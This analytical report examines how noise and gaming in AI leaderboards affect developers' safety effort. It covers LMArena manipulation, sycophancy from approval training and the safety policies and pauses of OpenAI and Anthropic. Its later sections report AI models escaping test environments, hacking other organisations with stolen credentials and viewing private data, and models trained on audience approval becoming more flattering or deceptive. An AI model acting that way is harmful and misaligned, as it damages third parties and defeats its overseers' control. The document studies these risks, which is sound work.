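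Noise also rewards a developer for releasing more models. If two equal developers have one model each in a ranking, each has an even chance of coming first. If one of them adds a second, equally good model, all three are equally likely to come first, so that developer's chance rises to two-thirds. With an error of 5 points, a developer with only one model would need to improve it by about 3 points to get the same advantage. A developer that releases more often for this reason has less time to test each model.

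Noise also protects less if a developer sees the scores before it decides. If a developer learns that it is half a point behind and can still add a point before the ranking appears, it knows that the shortcut would probably put it first, so the shortcut is worth nearly all of the 100 units instead of 5.6. Lazear and Rosen's contestants choose their effort before they know how lucky they will be, whereas AI developers can test a model repeatedly before releasing it.

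### Who reacts to small differences?

At least one developer seems to care about differences well within the margin of error. Forlini found that OpenAI changed Astra's published coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. Two Stanford researchers she interviewed, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told her that scores often change just before a launch because the test setup is still changing. Whatever the reason, updating a number on a web page takes little effort, so the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a safety test for 0.2 points.

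Rankings also reach investors without their margins of error. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), from the bank MUFG's weekly AI report, presents Arena's results as a numbered list of names. The top two entries are versions of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Investors can't tell from the list which models are effectively tied, but they may not base any investment on it.

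Forlini writes that topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and recruit engineers, but she gives no figures. In the OpenRouter data, most usage went to models that scored well below the best, which suggests that many users don't choose a model because it ranks first.

Comparing nearly tied models could settle the question, because chance largely decides which of them ranks first. Political scientists use the same method to compare candidates who barely won an election with those who barely lost. Researchers could check whether developers that narrowly missed first place released their next model sooner, or tested it less, than those that narrowly took it. There are so few developers, however, that collecting enough cases would take years.

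### Tiers and intervals instead of ranks

Arena already publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which is the range of ranks the model could have, given the margins of error. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above its lowest. In a version of Arena's ranking from 18 November 2026 that leaves out tied votes, the model in 24th place could be anywhere from 9th to 48th.

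Arena uses a generous rule for ties: two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the same ranking, first place has a spread of 1 to 3 and fourth place has a spread of 3 to 11. They therefore count as tied, even though the lowest plausible score for first place is above the highest for fourth.

Ordinary intervals become less reliable when people check them repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo simulated a test of six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times as they came in. Intervals meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time led to at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

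Khosravi and Huo's alternative uses imaginary bets. For each pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit and stakes part of it on one model outscoring the other on each question. If that model isn't really better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the test continues. The method combines the gamblers' results, rules out any ordering of the models that the evidence strongly contradicts, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

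Evaluators can publish the results as tiers. If the evidence shows that models A and B are both better than C, and that C is better than D, but doesn't show whether A or B is better, then A and B are in the first tier, C is in the second and D is in the third. The method requires a fixed list of models that all answer the same questions, so it doesn't suit a ranking like Arena's, which relies on votes and keeps adding models.

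Tiers could greatly reduce the reward for a small shortcut. In the example of two equal developers with errors of 5 points, they could share the prize unless one leads by more than the 95% margin of error for the gap, about 14 points. One more point of performance would then raise a developer's expected share of the prize by only 0.8 percentage points, instead of 5.6. In the earlier example, skipping the safety tests would bring in 0.8 units and cost 4, so the developer would do the tests.

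Tiers with fixed cutoffs could instead increase the pressure on developers close to a cutoff. If every model that scores at least 80% gets a top grade, a developer whose model's true performance is exactly 80% would raise its chance of that grade by about 8 percentage points by improving the model by one point. The same improvement would add 5.6 percentage points to its chance of winning a contest for first place, where its rival's measurement error also affects the result. Developers far from the cutoff would gain little from a small improvement.

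The benefit of statistical tiers also depends on whether customers and investors treat tied models as equal. Arena still gives each model a unique rank and sorts the list by it, so anyone who copies only the ranks loses the information about ties. As votes accumulate and the margins of error shrink, models that shared a tier separate, and developers again benefit from small improvements.

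## What happens to safety when a ranking can be gamed?

Random measurement error helps one developer as often as another, but developers can also game a ranking, which means raising a published score without a matching rise in the ability it should reflect. A developer can train a model on test questions, try many versions and publish only the best result, enter several near-copies of one model, or tune a model's style to voters' tastes.

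Vote data and developers' statements show that some gaming of rankings happens. Its effect on safety effort is harder to establish, and most of the argument relies on economic theory. The main exception is honesty, for which the evidence includes one well-documented case and a set of experiments.

### Meta's Llama 4

The best-known case of tuning a model to voters' taste is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of one of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on LMArena (now Arena), behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta offered a different version of Maverick for download. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences. Meta's launch announcement, which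 Willison also quoted, did credit the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version".

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In them, the customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had not clearly broken a rule, since LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

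Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder reported that LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta on several other points in the same interview, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits what LMArena had found.

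He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. Gaming a ranking can therefore seriously harm a developer if outsiders discover it. In this case they could do so quickly because anyone could download the public model and compare.

### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tried many versions before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed two million Arena votes on 243 models, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main ranking in March 2025 alone, or 43 including the separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants on the main ranking between January and March.

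Publishing only the highest score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good, because it usually belongs to a variant that was lucky with its voters. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among 27 equally good variants is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. The table converts this into rating points, using the margin-of-error formula for Arena votes. LMArena required at least 1,000 votes for a rating.

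| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, at 1,000 votes each | In points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from its own simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

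The top fifteen models in Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026 were within 34 points of each other, so even 11 points would move a model four or five places on average.

Arena also argues that helping developers find their best version is good. This is partly right, because real variants differ. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the winner's published score will be about 24 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck. The other 17 are a real advantage with voters, but that advantage may consist of longer answers and more emoticons.

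*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the effect of luck directly by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The experiment therefore shows how much a developer can gain by chance from entering several copies and picking the best score, but it doesn't reveal a fault in Arena's statistics. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

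Private testing also gives a developer more of the requests that Arena's users type. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the experiment can't show how far a model would rise in the live ranking, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

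Both sides have an interest in the outcome of this dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena (2025) included neither measure in the policy it adopted in September 2025. The policy lets all developers test several variants privately and withdraw them, subject to capacity, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

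If the old votes still count, new votes only gradually reduce the part of a score that came from luck. For the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants, adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would reduce that excess from about 13 points to 6. Counting only the new votes would remove it immediately.

### Copies, dishonest votes and training for the test

When a ranking is noisy, a developer benefits from entering more models, even if the extra ones are near-copies of its best. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this a lottery-ticket effect.

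Hays and colleagues then simulated the effect of adding copies of models to Arena. They treated the published ratings of 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and drew new votes at random. A single copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories with few votes and for models with many close rivals. The simulation assumed that voters behave exactly as Arena's statistical method supposes, so the weakness would remain even if every vote were honest.

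People can also vote dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a stored set of about 100,000 Arena votes to test several kinds of manipulation, including casting insincere votes, submitting requests that suit one model, and adding other models to the list. Each could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination could raise it by up to 45. These results show what is possible rather than what has happened, because some of the attacks would take thousands of votes and the operators of a live ranking can look for suspicious activity.

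Developers can game rankings based on test scores in a different way, by training a model on the test questions to raise its score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer must train on to reach first place, treating the datasets as voters and the models as candidates in an election. The number depends on how the ranking combines the datasets. If a model trails by 2 points on the average of nine equally weighted datasets, a gain of more than 18 points on one of them puts it in front. If the ranking instead counts how many datasets each model wins, a large gain on one dataset adds only one win, so the developer may have to train on several.

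### Tests that are harder to game

A developer may train for a test mainly because it expects its rivals to do so. *Leaderboard Incentives* describes this as a game in which a designer first chooses how to run the test, and developers then decide how much to spend on improvements that help only with that test. Under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one of them would do better by changing its choice.

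A simple contest shows how this can happen. Two developers with equally good models compete for a prize of 10 units, and each unit spent on test-specific training adds a point to a model's score. If both spend 4, either can take the whole prize by spending slightly more. They keep outbidding each other until one more point would bring a developer's spending above the value of the prize. One developer then does better by spending nothing, which lets the other cut its spending too, and the bidding starts again.

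The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the test's designer gives every model the same training for the test before scoring it. For example, a model might score 78 because its developer prepared it for the test, while a better model scores 74 without preparation. The same training might raise the first model only to 79, because it has already gained most of the benefit, and the second to 83. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tune-before-test leads to a single equilibrium in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. In practice, the designer must be able to train each model, and developers of closed models would have to allow this.

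Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a remedy for near-copies. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model may score higher than any model its developer placed above it. If two identical copies score 1,490 and 1,510, and the developer has placed the first copy on top, both end up with 1,490. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average it gains almost nothing from the second one.

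The rule can also penalise an honest developer. If the developer's best closed model scores low with voters by chance, that score pulls down the open-weight model below it, which might otherwise have ranked first among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each category, or only to models whose margins of error overlap.

Neither remedy helps with abilities that the test leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that no fixed, published set of tasks can reward work on anything outside it, such as an unknown aspect of safety. The paper suggests choosing the tasks at random and keeping them secret. A developer that thinks a hidden test might include resistance to misuse has a reason to work on it, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing it. This works only while developers believe that the tests are broader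 than they are.

Each published result gives away some of the secret. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the loss from narrow training grows in proportion to

m / (m + F)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 possible tasks, assuming that a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points.

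| Tasks per round | Standard error of a score | Limit on the loss after 10 rounds, as a share of its maximum | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 points | 9% | 33% |
| 100 | 3 points | 50% | 83% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep finding new kinds of tasks, because new questions of the same kinds only delay the leak.

The tasks a ranking includes may also affect which abilities developers work on. Raman and colleagues studied eight Arena categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers still kept some of their own strengths and weaknesses.

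None of the ranking's eight categories measures safety, and in Raman and colleagues' theory, developers get no reward for improving an ability that has no weight in the evaluation. But developers might have made the same investments without the ranking, because users want models that are good at coding and mathematics.

### Work that the ranking doesn't count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding the measured tasks more strongly draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed salary can therefore be best, even when the employer can measure one task well.

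Suppose a developer has 100 staff-weeks to divide between raising its score and safety work. Both have diminishing returns, so it values t weeks of work on the score at p√t and s weeks of safety work at 10√s. Total value is highest when t/s = (p/10)². The developer therefore spends 50 weeks on safety when p is 10, 20 weeks when p is 20, and 10 weeks when p is 30.

Gaming can act like an increase in p. If a week of training for the test raises the score twice as much as a week of research, work on the score becomes twice as attractive, and some of the extra time spent on it comes from safety work. The effect depends on the type of gaming. Tuning a model to a long list of tests can occupy a large team for months, but entering a copy of a finished model takes almost no work and doesn't pull staff away from safety.

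The argument is weaker if safety work also raises the score, or if a developer has separate budgets for safety work and for raising the score. No study has measured how developers' safety work changes when a ranking becomes more important or easier to game.

### Pleasing users at the cost of honesty

Gaming can also change a model's behaviour directly. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter.

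On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

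The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measured results were good.

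This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's problem, since OpenAI could measure users' approval but not honesty, and based its decision on approval. But the ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, and OpenAI doesn't mention wanting to climb a ranking in its account. A developer could cause the same failure by training on Arena users' votes, and LMArena's policy is to share conversations with developers to help them improve unreleased models.

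In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training language models to win over an audience. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and chose one.

One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The table shows the results for text feedback.

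| Task and problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

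The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about one post in 60 to one in 21. In one example, the trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

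The trained models also won more often. Qwen won 57.5% of the social media comparisons against its untrained version, and Llama won 54.9% of the election comparisons and 55.9% of the sales comparisons against its own. To check that the gain wasn't limited to a simulated audience, El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

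The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales gain of 6.3 percentage points came from training it to imitate preferred pitches, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Some of the dishonesty may come from the extra training itself rather than from what the audience rewarded. Imitating preferred sales pitches increased Qwen's misrepresentation by 57% but increased its sales by only 0.08 percentage points. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two causes.

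The experiments still support the narrower conclusion that a developer can unintentionally make a model less honest while making it more popular. Larger models with more safety training might resist this better, but the GPT-4o update shows that they aren't immune.

### When gaming replaces real progress

Gaming might also make AI development safer in one respect. A developer that can gain ten points by tuning a model's style has less need to build a more capable model, which might also be better at breaking into computers. The published score then overstates both the model's usefulness and its danger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives some support for this, since training on Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

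A test that nobody can game isn't necessarily good for safety. Tune-before-test would stop rewarding test-specific training, and developers might put the time they save into safety or into real capability. But a more accurate capability ranking makes a contest more decisive, which in the race models usually leads developers to take more risk.

Rivals may react to a gamed score as if it were real. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a developer with a capability lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard's gamed score makes the lead look like 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.17, although neither developer's capability has changed. Even a leader that tests the laggard's model and finds the score inflated may still have to respond if its investors and customers believe the score.

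The benefit is also likely to be temporary. Customers who use a model every day will find out what it can do. If it is worse than its inflated score suggested, the developer still has to catch up and has less time to do it.

### Would a safety ranking help?

If developers neglect safety because rankings leave it out, one answer is to rank safety too. In the example of 100 staff-weeks, a developer that earned as much for safety as for its score would return to an even split. Customers could also use a safety ranking to learn about dangers they can't observe themselves.

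The best-known attempt to grade AI companies on safety is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Outside experts grade each company from A to F in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In July 2025, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

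The grades were lower in the first edition, in December 2024, when Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, and Meta got an F. Meta rose to a D by July 2025. The institute changed its list of indicators between the two editions, so the higher grades may not mean that companies responded to the index. Meta also published a safety framework in February 2025, but it had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the index existed.

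The index grades companies largely on what they say and disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy, which takes much less work than following it.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem but may measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each model a capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on several popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, closely tracked general capability. A developer can therefore climb a ranking based on such tests by building a more capable model, with no additional safety work. On other tests, such as one that measures hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to do worse.

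Ren and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks measure something that doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable. Developers could then no longer raise their safety scores just by making models more capable, but they could still game the tests. For example, a model that refuses every request about chemistry would do well on a test of misuse but be useless to a chemistry student. To limit gaming, a safety ranking would have to include harmless requests too and keep some of its tests secret.

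No published study measures whether a safety ranking has changed what developers do before a release. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing practices that a ranking grades with similar ones that it doesn't. If companies improved only the graded practices after each edition, the ranking would probably be the reason. Researchers would still need to check whether the models had become harder to misuse, because companies might have improved only their paperwork.

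## What have developers done when a rival was ahead?

The race models predict that a developer will cut its safety effort when a rival is close, and that a clear leader can be careful without losing its lead. Developers' written policies and decisions are the most direct evidence of whether they behave this way. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company is usually the main source for the reasons behind its own decisions.

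### Safety policies that mention rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote in the announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective (presumably than its rival's).

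A rival's model triggers this clause only if it is dangerous and poorly protected, not just better than OpenAI's. Once a rival has released such a model, OpenAI can more easily argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers who use the rival's model do 100 units of harm a year. If OpenAI then loosened the safeguards on a similar model, the harm might rise by only 5 units, because most attackers would already have the help they need. If OpenAI had loosened them first, it would have added nearly 100 units.

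Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal obligations, still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic has made its commitments depend more on what its competitors do. Its earlier policies committed it to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced those policies and included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains that if Anthropic paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and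 Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The table summarises the appendix in the July version.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
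| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment in the first row ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Suppose it is five months ahead, regards anything over two months as significant, and needs four months to make its model safe. If its rivals keep their pace, its lead will shrink to two months after it has waited three, and it may then continue with a month of safety work unfinished. With a lead of six months or more, it would have to finish the work. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader's safety depends on the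 size of its lead.

None of the three commitments requires a delay if Anthropic has a close competitor that neglects safety, the most dangerous situation in the race models. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added a clarification to this effect in version 3.1, in April.

The first two commitments also apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. The threshold is met when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition requires progress to speed up overall, so it would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

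According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If METR was comparing that pace with the likely pace without AI, its finding doesn't show that Anthropic is near the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, says the change is smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not.

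*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability level would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A rule like this gives developers a reason to understate their models' abilities, even when they want to rank first and so also have a reason to overstate them.

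The February rewrite is the clearest written evidence that competition has weakened a developer's safety commitment, because Anthropic gives competition as the reason. But it wasn't a response to a particular rival's release. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen".

### Faster testing and a "code red"

OpenAI released its revised framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Leads at the top of Epoch AI's index also became much shorter over the same period.

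The race models would predict these two trends, but a single company's history can't show that one caused the other. OpenAI also had more experience by 2025, and its new framework combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automation can make a review shorter without making it less thorough. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which tests OpenAI ran on each model, how long they took, and which ones it dropped.

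In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. A rival's product clearly changed OpenAI's priorities. But staff can improve a product without testing it less, so the episode is evidence about safety only if OpenAI moved people off safety work or shortened its tests to release something sooner.

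### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the best-documented decisions of 2026, by contrast, developers delayed models. They did so during a series of incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. The table gives the dates and details from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its AI used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face |
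| 30 July | Anthropic | A review of 141,000 evaluation runs found that Claude had hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May; Google disclosed this after a newspaper's inquiry |

OpenAI's first pause was a response to one of these incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. He said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

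OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was not obviously behind at the time. It trailed Anthropic in revenue, but it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and was winning a larger share of business spending on OpenRouter.

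A company with a successful new product can more easily hold back the next one, as the theory of leads predicts. But the halt has at least two other possible explanations. A model that exceeds its authority endangers the customers who use it, so OpenAI might have lost business by releasing it. The company was also under political pressure, and it signed the White House Accord the day after the halt.

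OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks after the halt, so it was not out of the market for long. If it had to train GPT-6.2 as a new model rather than correct the halted one, the halt cost it much more than seven weeks of sales.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic's longest reported delay came when it believed it was ahead. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He estimated that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. This fits the prediction that a developer with a large lead can give up some of it for safety. However, Amodei heads the company and made his estimate several months after the delay.

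Anthropic's next major delay affected pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to better protect its intellectual property and model weights from theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

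On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He wrote that the delay, of at least six weeks, was to improve both security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough.

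If a typical lead of a few months means three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. But a delay in pretraining doesn't postpone the finished model by the same amount. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Other measures could delay Anthropic by more than the six weeks. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the setbacks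 "costly delays".

Anthropic still had new products to sell, having released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches argues that the company therefore lost nothing it could have sold that quarter. This is probably true of the pretraining delay, which affects later models, but less true of the pause on general releases.

### Was Anthropic ahead, and what else could explain the delay?

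Anthropic led OpenAI in revenue by a wide margin, but it did not lead every capability ranking. Google's two Gemini 4 models were first and second in Arena's ranking of 22 November. But Anthropic had decided on the delay by late October, so that ranking is weak evidence of where it thought it stood at the time. The company did warn investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

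Anthropic also had a reason to delay that would apply even to a company that cared only about profits. Better protection of its weights makes it harder for a rival or a foreign government to steal a product that is very expensive to build. The prospectus, as NDTV describes it, mentions only this reason for the delay, while Amodei's essay adds alignment.

Anthropic had taken other precautions after incidents, although Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay was not a response to one. Four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, then viewed a person's private data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. These incidents may have made its managers more cautious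 in general, even if none directly caused the November delay.

Reputation is another possible motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once Anthropic's closest allies. Amodei also asked for legislation in the essay, and a company that has already accepted a delay can argue more convincingly for a rule for all developers.

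Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought six weeks would not decide who wins the market. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so the price may already have reflected most of the bad news.

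Outsiders can't easily check how long the delay was. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. Tech Trenches still believes some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The METR evaluators now working with Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates if the company gives them enough access.

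### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Anthropic now waits 14 days on its own before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement. In his essay, Amodei calls for a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period.

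UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Gan's model would predict this. If competition explains the whole difference, it has cut the waiting period by at least three-quarters.

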